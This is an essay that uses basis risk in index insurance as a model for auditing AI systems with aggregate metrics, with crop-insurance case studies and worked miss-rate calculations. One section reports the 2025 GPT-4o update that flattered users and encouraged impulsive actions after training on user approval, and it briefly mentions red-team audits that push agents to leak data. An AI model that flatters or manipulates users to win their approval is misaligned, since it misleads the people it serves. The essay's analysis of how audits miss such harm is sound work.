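# Basis risk as a model for auditing AI with aggregate metrics: when a regional trigger misses individual harm

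## How index insurance works and what it has in common with an AI audit

Index insurance pays customers according to a measurement for a whole area, such as its rainfall, rather than what each of them lost. Insurers, governments and aid agencies have offered it to farmers in many countries, mostly since the 1990s. Its best-known weakness is basis risk, the risk that the measurement doesn't match an individual's loss. People who audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem because they often judge a system by an average, such as its error rate or a satisfaction score. The average can be good even when some of the people it covers are seriously harmed.

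A farmer might grow maize twenty kilometres from the nearest weather station and hold a policy that pays if the station records too little rain in the weeks when maize flowers. If storms pass over the station but miss her land, her crop can die while the gauge records normal rainfall. The insurer then owes her nothing, even though the gauge works and nobody has cheated her. Because she has paid the premium, she is poorer than she would have been without the policy. *Innovations in Index Insurance*, from the MRR Innovation Lab, a research group at the University of California, Davis, makes this point about households in her position.

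### Loss-based insurance and the cost of a visit

In ordinary insurance, the customer chooses which perils to cover and pays a premium. When a loss occurs, an adjuster usually assesses it and the insurer pays according to the damage, according to the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2026), a US trade body. The trade calls this indemnity insurance, though "loss-based insurance" is a plainer name.

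Small farms are hard to insure when an adjuster has to visit each one. *Agricultural Insurance*, by Ceballos, Hazell and colleagues, explains that insurers have only a short time around harvest to assess crop damage, and that many farms in poorer countries are remote. *Affordable insurance for smallholder farmers and herders*, from CGIAR, an international partnership of agricultural research centres, describes farms too small for an insurer to inspect economically. A trip to a one-hectare plot takes about as long as a trip to a ten-hectare one, but the smaller plot brings in far less premium.

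Paying for actual losses also creates moral hazard, meaning that insurance weakens a person's reason to prevent the loss. Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez (2022) point out in *Index Insurance and Basis Risk* that a farmer who works to save a half-ruined crop gets a smaller payment. Yields depend on both effort and luck, and an insurer who cannot watch the field cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

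The United States began a federal crop insurance programme in 1938, and by the 1970s many countries ran loss-based schemes that covered a wide range of causes of crop loss. By the end of that decade, the subsidies came to several billion dollars a year worldwide. Ceballos and colleagues describe a review of programmes in six countries, including Brazil, Japan and the United States, that led to a conference in 1982. The reviewers concluded that the schemes had failed in their main purposes and had encouraged farmers to take excessive risks. Governments closed or rebuilt most of the schemes by the end of the century, but loss-based cover is still the most common form of agricultural insurance in the world, according to the environmental organisation EDF.

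### The index contract, step by step

An index insurance contract bases payments on a published number instead of an adjuster's assessment of the loss. Many insurers sell the same thing as "parametric" insurance, and *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (2026) uses the two names interchangeably. One example is the rainfall plan that the US Department of Agriculture offers to ranchers and hay growers. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage* (2024) explains the rules in enough detail to follow a payment from start to finish.

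The measure is precipitation over a two-month period. The insurance agency uses unaltered figures from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and climate agency. A rancher picks at least two such periods, ideally those when the local grass needs rain.

The area is one square of a grid, a quarter of a degree on each side, or about 28 kilometres from north to south. NOAA estimates the square's rainfall each day from at least four reporting stations near the centre, and the stations may change from day to day. This makes the estimate hard to trace to any particular place, including a ranch.

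The trigger is the index value at which a payment becomes due. An index of 100 stands for the square's average rainfall in that period since 1948. The rancher sets the trigger by choosing a coverage level, so 90 per cent coverage means a trigger of 90. If the final index is 84, the insurer pays. If it is 93, the insurer pays nothing, even to a rancher whose own land had no rain.

Every producer in the square who bought that cover then receives a payment. They don't need to file a claim, as the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Pasture, Rangeland, Forage* explains, and nobody inspects the grass. Some index contracts pay a fixed sum once the index crosses the trigger, while others pay more the further the index moves past it.

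Besides rainfall, an index can use satellite readings of vegetation or the average harvest of an area. India's national scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, covers over 41 million farmers, according to UNDP's *How India scaled crop insurance for millions of farmers* (2026). Subrata Mondal, who heads one of its insurers, says in Rural Voice's *Fasal Bima* that claims depend mainly on the average yield of a defined insurance unit, not on each farmer's field. Average yield is a more direct measure of farmers' losses than rainfall because it is based on harvests, but it can still miss a loss on an individual farm.

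There are three main reasons to accept such an indirect measure. It is cheap, since the insurer sends nobody to the farm. It is fast, because nobody has to agree on the damage once the figure is out. And a farmer has little influence over the payout, since neglecting his own field does not make the whole district dry. The USDA Risk Management Agency designed the US plan for livestock producers who do not keep detailed hay records, so it also works where the evidence for a loss-based claim would be missing, a problem familiar to anyone who has audited an organisation.

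### Basis risk in both directions

Because the index is independent of the farmer, she can't influence it, but it also may not match her loss. The USDA Risk Management Agency tells ranchers that they may lose production and receive nothing, or receive a payment without having lost any production. Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo (2016), in *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection*, call the uncovered loss "downside" basis risk and the unneeded payment "upside" basis risk. The term "basis risk" comes from financial markets, where a trader who hedges a barrel of oil with a forward contract runs the risk that the two prices differ.

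In *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance*, Gao, Yang and Liu (2024) use a diagram to show how the gap arises. They draw a storm as a circle, and a farm and a weather station as two points. If a severe storm covers both points, the farmer has a loss and receives a payout, and if it covers neither, there is no loss and no payout. A storm that covers only the farm causes a loss without a payout, which they score as −1. One that covers only the station triggers a payout without a loss, which they score as +1.

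They then simulated 100 such contracts over 1,000 years. The average scores of individual contracts ran from about −0.20 to +0.20, but the score for the whole portfolio was 0.005. This is weak evidence about real contracts, because the balance comes largely from the model's design, which is not biased towards either kind of error. Still, adding overpayments to underpayments can give a total near zero, even though a farmer whose crop has died gets nothing from a neighbour's overpayment. For a related reason, *NatPar* (2026), a paper on natural catastrophe cover, defines basis risk as loss minus payout and argues for reporting the whole distribution of that difference instead of a single number.

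The two errors also affect different people. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025) points out that payments above the loss raise premiums and can threaten the insurer's solvency, while payments below it leave customers without the protection they bought. Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez put the chance of an uncovered loss at 16 to 36 per cent across studies of existing programmes. With a trigger, a small difference in the measurement can decide whether a farmer is paid. Jha, in *Who Decides If Your Crop Died*, imagines a policy against salt water that pays at 4.5 grams of salt per litre, so a farmer whose crop is already dead at 4.2 grams gets no money.

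Jamaica had a $150 million catastrophe bond, which gives investors' money to the government if a storm meets set conditions. Hurricane Beryl did significant damage in 2024, but its air pressure did not meet the threshold, so the bond paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa met the conditions in October 2025, and Jamaica received the full amount, according to You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*. In Zambia, insured farmers got back about a third of their premiums in the drought of 2022, while benchmark products paid two to four times the premium, according to Columbia SIPA's *Building Farmer Resilience* (2026). The Zambian product underpaid farmers as a group in the kind of year it was designed for, so the shortfall was not limited to a few unlucky farmers in a region the index had measured well.

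Better instruments can reduce such failures but cannot remove basis risk. *An Audit Rule to Protect Farmers in Case an Insurance Index Fails*, from the AMA Innovation Lab, explains that an index predicts the average loss in an area, not the loss on each farm. Some mismatch between the index and individual farms' losses will therefore remain even when the average is exactly right.

### What an AI audit is, and why auditors use averages

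An AI audit examines how an AI system performs in use and whom it may harm. Auditors often examine the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on or for other people, such as a hospital, bank or benefits office. Cathy O'Neil, whose company ORCAA carries out such audits, begins by asking, "For whom could this fail?" MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends examining one use at a time, because the same model can help people in one setting and disadvantage them in another. Some auditors attack the system directly. Fortune (2025) describes a start-up, AIUC, that tries to make AI agents leak data or act dangerously during its audits, and also sells standards and liability insurance.

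A full answer to O'Neil's question would require someone to look at what happened to each person. Auditors can seldom do that. A busy system may decide more cases in a day than a team could read in a year, and the records hold medical or financial details that the deployer may be unable or unwilling to share. Review is also slow and expensive, since a competent reader has to reconstruct each decision and often find out what happened to the person afterwards. In practice, people review only a sample. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* criticizes many companies for choosing a share of decisions for human review, such as 5, 10 or 20 per cent, before asking what harm a wrong decision could do.

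So the auditor uses an aggregate proxy metric, a figure averaged over many cases that stands in for harm the auditor does not observe directly. Civitaas Insights' *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* explains that evaluators use proxies because direct measurement may be impractical or impossible. In its example, evaluators ask AI systems about knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind to test whether the systems could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

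These metrics differ in how directly they measure harm, as farm indexes do. An error rate is like an average yield because it averages over the wrong decisions, provided someone has correctly identified which decisions were wrong. A satisfaction score is more like rainfall. It may correlate with harm, but a person can be satisfied with bad advice, and someone the system wrongly turned away may never see the survey.

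Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 applications, and the auditor has agreed to demand changes if more than 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong. The audit finds 300 wrong decisions, or 3 per cent, and the system passes. But 120 of those errors are among the 200 applicants with irregular working hours, so the system has failed 60 per cent of them and fewer than 2 per cent of everyone else. An overall error rate of 6 per cent would have created the opposite problem, because suspending the system would also have delayed the 9,400 applicants it had treated correctly.

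| Index insurance | AI audit | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | Affected person | One applicant |
| Region | Group | All 10,000 applicants |
| Index | Metric | Share of decisions that are wrong |
| Trigger | Intervention threshold | More than 5 per cent wrong |
| Uncovered loss | Unnoticed harm | A wrongful refusal when the overall rate is 3 per cent |
| Payment without a loss | Intervention without harm | A delay for someone whom the system treated correctly |

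An AI audit differs from index insurance in three ways that matter to an auditor. Harm from an AI system may not be concentrated in one region, so the people harmed may live far apart and share only a dialect, an illness or an unusual work history. The audited party may be able to influence the metric, whereas a farmer cannot change the weather. An audit also makes no payouts, so detecting harm does not help the person harmed until someone acts on the result.

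No published work appears to have used basis risk as a model for auditing AI, although there are related ideas. Munich Re and Mosaic Insurance sell cover for AI performance failures with a "parametric-like" structure, which Reinsurance News reports settles claims on measurable performance data without long investigations. This applies the index idea to insuring AI vendors and deployers, not to finding the people their systems harm. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) both address the risk that many customers of one model suffer losses together, which concerns an insurer's total exposure. *NatPar* calls basis risk an "auditable interface", but it is referring to audits of catastrophe insurance.

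Applying basis risk to AI is therefore an argument by analogy. Crop insurance can give an auditor questions to ask and ways of counting, but its results are not evidence about AI. A failure rate from Indian or Zambian fields can't be used to estimate how many people an error-rate audit overlooks. That estimate requires examining cases from the AI system itself.

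## Deciding which harm the audit covers and choosing the metric

Before collecting any figures, an auditor has to decide which harm the audit covers and how severe it must be to qualify. The auditor also has to decide whether to count people, decisions or conversations, and which metric to use as a proxy for the harm.

At a benefits office with several branches, an AI system reads each application and drafts a decision, which a caseworker signs. The auditor is worried about wrongful refusal, where the office turns away someone who has a right to the money. Nobody knows how often this happens, but each month reviewers at each branch compare a sample of decisions with the case files and mark each one as a pass or a fail. The auditor uses each branch's monthly failure rate as the metric and sets the trigger at 3 per cent. When a branch reaches the trigger, its staff must stop using the AI drafts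 and reread that month's refusals. Below the trigger, nothing happens, even if the branch wrongly refused an applicant.

### The harm

Morsink and colleagues point out that people use "basis risk" for two failures. A drought policy may fail to pay when drought ruins the crop, which they call insured peril basis risk. Its payments may also fail to match the farmer's losses from any cause, which they call production smoothing basis risk. Named-peril basis risk and all-cause basis risk are plainer terms.

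Morsink and colleagues give the example of Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana. Lack of rain had caused most of her losses over ten years, so she insured 1,000 cedi of maize against drought for a premium of 100 cedi. The rain gauge was only two kilometres from her field. Once insured, she borrowed money for high-yielding seed, fertiliser and pesticide. Then locusts damaged the maize, and floods before the harvest destroyed what was left. The policy paid nothing because there had been no shortage of rain. It had worked properly as drought cover, so they count this as an all-cause failure but not a named-peril failure. Angela lost her premium and still had a loan to repay. She had savings and planned to renew the policy, but her neighbour Astrid had none and probably could not.

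Which failure matters more depends on who is assessing the policy. An insurer has a legal duty to pay for the peril in the contract, while a donor who subsidises the premium to reduce poverty cares whether the family can eat. Morsink and colleagues add that it would be irresponsible to sell drought cover where floods cause most losses just because drought cover is easier to design. Angela's policy avoids this problem because drought had been her main danger.

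An audit can measure one harm accurately and miss another that occurred. Suppose the quality check correctly finds that the benefits office wrongly refuses almost nobody. The AI system may still set some payments far too low. It may also ask for a document that homeless applicants cannot get, so that they give up before the office makes a decision that reviewers could sample. The auditor can accurately report that wrongful refusals are below the limit, but would be wrong to report that the system is not harming applicants. The audit covers only wrongful refusals, just as Angela's policy covered drought but not locusts.

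The easiest remedy is to name the harm in the finding and list the harms left out. A regulator acting for the applicants would also have to find out how they fared overall. This is probably harder for an auditor than for an insurer. In the Indian rainfall scheme that Morsink and colleagues studied, officials had recorded harvests but not why they were poor, so only the all-cause figure could be calculated. A benefits office, by contrast, has a record of every refusal but very little information about what happened to the applicant afterwards.

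### The level that counts as serious

Morsink and colleagues treat a loss as catastrophic when a farmer loses more than 70 per cent of her average yield. They offer this threshold as an example and call the choice a policy decision. The threshold could also be based on consequences, so that a loss counts as catastrophic once it forces a family to sell assets or take children out of school.

An auditor can define the threshold for serious harm as an amount, such as a refusal that costs the applicant a tenth of her income, or as a consequence, such as missed rent. The amount is easier to find in a file. The consequence is closer to what people mean by serious harm, but someone usually has to ask the applicant about it. A low threshold counts many trivial errors, while a high one may leave too few cases to learn from. The auditor should put the threshold in writing before the results arrive,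 because afterwards the deployer has an interest in a threshold just above its worst cases.

In the example, the auditor counts every wrongful refusal as serious, because the office only supports people who cannot otherwise cover basic costs.

### The unit

The same system can look quite different depending on what the auditor counts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the model, reports that the share of factual claims containing an error was 26 per cent lower for the main GPT-5 model than for its predecessor, GPT-4o, while the share of responses containing at least one major error was 44 per cent lower. Both figures describe the same improvement, but part of the difference between them comes from severity, because the first includes minor errors and the second counts only responses with major ones.

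Averages over messages are especially hard to interpret. Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's replies are harmful and each conversation has 20 replies. If the harmful replies fall at random, about 18 per cent of conversations contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). If the same number of harmful replies fill whole conversations, only 1 per cent of conversations are affected, but every reply in them is harmful. An auditor who wants to know how many people the chatbot harmed has to count people, or at least conversations.

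For benefits, the audit can count either decisions or applicants. Someone who applies three times and is wrongly refused each time is one harmed person but three bad decisions. In the example each applicant applies once, so the two counts agree, but a real office would have to link applications from the same person to count applicants.

Choosing a metric also means choosing how large a group to average over. Morsink and colleagues note that a village's average harvest is a fair guide to each household's position if neighbours share their losses fully. How much they share varies a great deal from place to place, and where they share little, the average hides the worst cases. Benefit applicants do not share losses at all, since the people the office approved do not pass part of the money on to the people it refused.

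### The metric

Morsink and colleagues recommend measuring loss by what an insurance policy protects: animal deaths if it replaces livestock, the harvest if it covers crops, and spending if it pays early so that herders can buy fodder before animals die. They also prefer to count bags of wheat rather than measure their value, because price changes make it harder to see whether payments follow losses.

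The best-known case of an AI system built on the wrong measure is software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software ranked patients by predicted medical costs, on the theory that sicker people cost more. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from about 18 to 47 per cent.

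This software predicted costs well, so it would have passed an audit of those predictions. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, Optum, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the bias by 84 per cent. New York's insurance and health regulators asked Optum's parent company to stop using the software unless it could show that the results were not discriminatory.

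The quality check at the benefits office has a similar weakness. Reviewers compare the decision with the file. If the AI system never asked for a payslip that would have proved the applicant's case, the file supports the refusal and the decision passes. The check also counts failures that harm nobody, such as a wrong date in a letter. So the failure rate measures how well decisions match their files, and the auditor assumes that wrongful refusals rise and fall with it. This assumption about how the office works can be false from the start or become false later.

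### Malawi: a model set up for the wrong maize

In Malawi, a drought insurer relied on an assumption that had become false. African Risk Capacity (2016), an African Union agency whose insurance company sells drought cover to governments, gave its account when it announced a payout to Malawi. Reeves (2017) gives a more critical account in *The wrong model for resilience*, written for the charity ActionAid.

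The agency's model uses satellite data to estimate whether a reference crop got enough rain. It uses that result to estimate how many people the drought has affected and what helping them would cost. Malawi paid $4.7 million for cover in the 2015/16 season. According to Reeves, a payout became due if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were in difficulty and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million.

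The president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May the government, with help from UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model's figure was 20,594, so the insurer owed nothing.

African Risk Capacity looked into the discrepancy. The satellite readings agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges, and the model had run correctly on its settings. The agency and Malawian researchers then did fieldwork and household surveys, and found that the settings were out of date. They were for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. That season's rain was particularly bad for the faster maize, which, Reeves explains, has no time to recover if a dry spell comes when it most needs water. By his account, about 60 per cent of the maize was the short-season kind, and putting this into the model raised its estimate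 of people affected to 2 million. In November 2016 the insurer issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million, which arrived in January 2017.

African Risk Capacity concluded that its model was sound and that the data supplied for it were at fault. Reeves disagrees. He says the payout came about eight months after Malawi had planned to receive it and covered about 2 per cent of a response costed at $395 million. The delay is a stronger complaint than the size, since the policy could never have paid more than $30 million. He also found that the agency had no agreed procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. A senior official told him that the agency had at first refused a review, while the agency said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop.

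They also differ over how much the maize setting explains. According to Reeves, an earlier analysis by the agency found that changing the variety raised the count, but not enough to trigger a payout. He points to other settings, including a definition of normal rainfall based on the previous five seasons. Most of those had been dry, so only two districts counted as unusually dry in 2016. Reeves was arguing against this kind of insurance in general, but both sides accept that the maize setting was wrong and that correcting it produced the payout.

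Even the corrected figure of 2 million is less than a third of 6.5 million. Part of the remaining gap was by design, because the model leaves out hunger caused by floods, pests and higher food prices, as well as the effects of the previous year's bad harvest. The maize error was a named-peril failure, because the policy covered drought and misjudged one that happened. Leaving out the people made hungry by floods or prices was an all-cause failure, and correcting the maize error would not have added them to the count.

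Reeves reports that the agency thought it may have made the mistake because it had concentrated on matching the model to past droughts instead of current farming. An AI auditor can easily focus on past problems in the same way. The benefits office may have designed its quality check when caseworkers wrote the decisions themselves and often got the arithmetic wrong. AI drafts might get the arithmetic right but misread irregular incomes. The check's failure rate would then fall after the office adopted the system, whether or not wrongful refusals also fell.

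Malawi had earlier spent four years holding drought contracts based on a national average. Reeves says they never paid out despite droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country. This is one reason for the benefits auditor to track each branch rather than the whole office.

### GPT-4o: good scores and a worse model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

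The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Results from offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new model and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

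A user's approval is a poor measure of sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was partly training the model to earn the approval that it then measured. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the sycophancy, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises the company for going ahead despite issues it had recognised. That is a fair criticism of how it handled the testers' doubts, but the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. The lack of a sycophancy evaluation seems the more serious failure, because OpenAI had named the harm in its own rules and then chosen metrics that did not measure it.

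Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on human judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and give direct feedback.

In August 2025 OpenAI published sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good result on such a test partly shows that the training worked as intended. Early measurements on real traffic, which are more persuasive, showed sycophancy down by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. In October OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for mental health.

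By 2026 it was testing these harms, and self-harm, in long simulated conversations, because some problems only appear after many exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT models released that August, has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI also tests how well models follow its rules as a whole, including those on personality and tone. It reports scores of 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026. Such a total helps compare models, but it could improve while sycophancy got worse.

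The August 2026 release involved a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments, released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. This time it had at least looked for the particular harm among real users, as well as whether they liked the model. But dangerous replies about self-harm are rare in ordinary use, so an online experiment has to be very large to detect a change in how often they occur. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that the next model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three kinds of conversation.

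None of these scores measures how often users come to harm. OpenAI builds the tests from difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI also replayed a representative set of real conversations with the new model. It estimated that, before any other safeguards, 99.9534 per cent of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs.

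Replaying real conversations also seems to predict change better than difficult prompts do. OpenAI recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for difficult prompts. Difficult prompts are good for finding failures, but an auditor shouldn't use them to estimate how common the failures are.

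### Checking for a stale or too narrow metric

A metric becomes outdated when its link to the harm changes, and checking the data for accuracy will not reveal this. Malawi's rainfall data were sound, and it took household surveys to find the mistake. An auditor can write down each assumption that connects the metric to the harm, with its date and source, and have someone ask the people doing the work whether it still holds. At the benefits office, caseworkers would be asked what the AI drafts get wrong now and whether the checklist would catch it.

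Some events should prompt this review even if none is scheduled, such as a new version of the model, a change in the benefit rules or a new kind of applicant. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and concluded afterwards that it should not treat any launch as small.

A second estimate from a different source also helps. In Malawi, the government's count was more than 300 times the model's, so one of them was clearly badly wrong. The benefits auditor could compare each branch's failure rate with the share of refusals that an appeal tribunal overturns. The two will never match exactly, because many people do not appeal. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large a disagreement calls for a review and who will carry it out, since Malawi had no such procedure and waited for months.

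To test whether the metric is too narrow, the auditor can start with known cases of harm. For example, the auditor could take twenty refusals that the tribunal overturned, remove the tribunal's rulings, and put the cases through the ordinary quality check. If most pass, the check is measuring something other than wrongful refusal, and lowering the trigger won't fix that.

This only works for harms that somebody has already identified. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to read users' responses and infer what went wrong, including kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. User complaints can also reveal such failures, though neither method will find an applicant who gave up without saying anything. Reviewers' unease can be another sign of an unidentified harm. The OpenAI testers could not say exactly what was wrong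 with the model, and the company had no rule for handling such doubts. An audit plan can include one, for example that if two experienced reviewers have doubts, someone must read a further sample of cases before the branch passes.

If the metric is stale or too narrow, the auditor can replace it or limit the finding to what it does measure. Replacing it makes new results hard to compare with past ones. OpenAI, for example, cautions against comparing scores across its system cards because its tests and grading methods change. The benefits office could run the old and new checks on the same decisions for a few months, to avoid mistaking a change in the checklist for a change in how many people the office wrongly refuses.

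## Measuring how often the metric misses people who were harmed

A metric can rest on sound assumptions and still miss most of the people a system harms. To measure how often it misses them, an auditor has to compare the trigger with what happened to individuals, including people in places where it never fired. Insurers can compare payouts with losses in the same way, but Morsink and colleagues found that insurers rarely did.

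### Four possible outcomes

A person either suffers a serious loss or does not, and the trigger either fires for that person or does not. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, describes the four combinations with three probabilities. The chance of a loss is p, the chance that the trigger fires is q, and the chance that a loss occurs without the trigger firing is r. The probabilities of the other three combinations follow by subtraction.

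| | Trigger does not fire | Trigger fires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious loss | 1 − q − r | q + r − p | 1 − p |
| Serious loss | r | p − r | p |
| Total | 1 − q | q | 1 |

A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires for someone who suffered no serious harm, which has probability q + r − p. The miss rate is r/p, the share of seriously harmed people for whom the trigger did not fire. Insurance papers call this rate the probability of catastrophic basis risk.

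The miss rate is easily confused with r, the share of all people who suffer a loss that the trigger misses. If 2 per cent of people suffer a loss and the trigger misses half of them, the miss rate is 50 per cent but r is only 1 per cent. An insurer or deployer could truthfully quote the 1 per cent and make a poor trigger sound excellent.

A trigger that fired at random would miss a share 1 − q of all losses, so r would equal p(1 − q). Clarke treats an index as a signal of loss only if r is below that value. This only requires the index to miss fewer losses than a lottery that pays equally often.

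In the table, r can never be less than p − q, because a trigger that fires for fewer people than suffer a loss must miss some of those losses. An audit that intervenes for 1 per cent of people when the system harms 2 per cent will miss at least half of the harmed people, however good the metric is.

If p and q stay the same, every extra miss comes with an extra false alarm, because the trigger still fires just as often and so must fire for someone who wasn't harmed. A more accurate index therefore reduces both errors. Making the trigger easier to reach, however, raises q, which usually reduces misses but adds false alarms.

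### India's weather policies

Morsink and colleagues filled in such a table for India's Weather Based Crop Insurance Scheme, which covered 9 million farmers. They had data on 270 policies in one state over nine years, or 2,430 observations. They pooled the policies because judging a single policy that pays once in ten years would take decades, and by then farming in the area would have changed.

The study defined a bad year as one in which the yield was 30 per cent of its average or less, and a significant payment as one larger than the commercial premium.

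| | No significant payment | Significant payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 1,481 | 801 | 2,282 |
| Bad year | 75 | 73 | 148 |
| Total | 1,556 | 874 | 2,430 |

The policies failed to make a significant payment in 75 of the 148 bad years, a miss rate of 51 per cent. They made such a payment in 801 of the 2,282 good years, or 35 per cent. In Clarke's notation, p is 6.1 per cent, q is 36 per cent and r is 3.1 per cent. The index was only slightly more informative than a lottery that paid equally often, which would have missed about 95 bad years and given r a value of 3.9 per cent.

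Overall agreement reveals little about how often the contract misses bad years, because they are so rare that good years almost entirely determine the figure. Payments and harvests agreed in 1,554 observations, or 64 per cent. A contract that never paid anybody would have agreed with the harvest in all 2,282 good years, or 94 per cent of observations. Harm from an AI system is often rare too, so an auditor shouldn't accept "the metric was right in 94 per cent of cases" as evidence that it finds harmed people.

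The 51 per cent is uncertain because it is based on only 148 bad years. If the observations were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. Neighbouring areas share weather, so the real margin is probably wider.

Morsink and colleagues give a second, much lower estimate from the same scheme. They fitted a smooth curve showing how the chance of a payment changes with the yield. At 30 per cent of the average yield, the chance of a payment was 67 per cent, so the miss rate was 33 per cent. This estimate is lower mainly because it counts any payment, even one smaller than the premium. They consider the curve more rigorous because it uses the full range of yields and lets the analyst move the threshold for a catastrophic loss. But the first estimate, 51 per cent, seems more useful for a farmer who has lost most of her crop, because a token payment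 does not help her much.

An auditor faces the same choice about what counts as the trigger firing. If a branch of the benefits office only receives an emailed request to take care, its wrongly refused applicants are no better off. In the running example, the trigger counts as fired only if staff reread the refusals.

Both Indian estimates use average yields for whole subdistricts, not single farms. A subdistrict loses 70 per cent of its crop only in a widespread disaster, which a regional index should detect most easily. The index therefore probably misses individual farmers' losses more often than subdistrict losses, as Morsink and colleagues also expect.

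### Why miss rates are hard to compare

Studies of the US rainfall plan for ranchers report rates that look lower. A rancher insures at least two periods of the year, so the policy can fail to pay in one or both. Belgacem and Parsons (2025), in *Quantifying Basis Risk in Rainfall Index Insurance*, compared the rainfall index with satellite-based estimates of grass growth in 176 grid squares in Nebraska from 1988 to 2023. During a grass shortage, the chance that neither period paid was 12 per cent on average, and the chance that only one did was 44 per cent. The paper cites earlier estimates of 26 to 43 per cent for three research ranches on the Great Plains.

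For the coast of south-central California, Feuz, Bosworth and colleagues found an 11 per cent chance that neither period brought a payment after a loss, and a 48 per cent chance that at least one did not. The 48 per cent includes these complete misses, but Nebraska's 44 per cent leaves them out. Including them raises the Nebraska figure to 56 per cent, so the Nebraska policies did worse than the Californian ones.

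The Nebraska study also counts much milder losses than the Indian one. A loss there means that grass growth fell below the coverage level, which ranged from 70 to 90 per cent of normal. For a policy covering February–March and April–May, raising the coverage level from 70 to 90 per cent cut complete misses from 26 to 15 per cent but raised partial misses from 30 to 42 per cent. These changes cannot all be attributed to a more sensitive trigger, because Belgacem and Parsons also broadened the definition of a loss when they raised the coverage level. To measure the effect of a new trigger, an auditor has to keep the definition of serious harm fixed.

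### How much help reaches the worst losses

A miss rate measures how many people are missed, but not how much each person receives. Morsink and colleagues therefore also use the catastrophic performance ratio, the average payment to a farmer with a catastrophic loss divided by the commercial premium. In the Indian data it was 1.01, so a farmer who had lost 70 per cent of her crop could expect to get back about what the policy cost, and hardly anything towards the crop. Morsink and colleagues treat even this ratio as an upper bound because the yields were subdistrict averages.

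Insurers more often report how much of the premium they return to customers over all years, which doesn't show how much a policy pays after a catastrophic loss. Two policies might both return 80 cents per dollar of premium overall, but if one pays $1.10 per dollar after a catastrophic loss and the other pays $6, only the second gives much protection.

Morsink and colleagues point out that the ratio has two factors: the average payment after a catastrophe relative to the average payment in all years, and the average payment in all years relative to the premium. An audit has no premium, but an auditor can still use the first factor by asking how much more likely a harmed person is than an average person to benefit from an intervention. In the Indian data, a significant payment was about 1.4 times as likely in a bad year as in a year picked at random.

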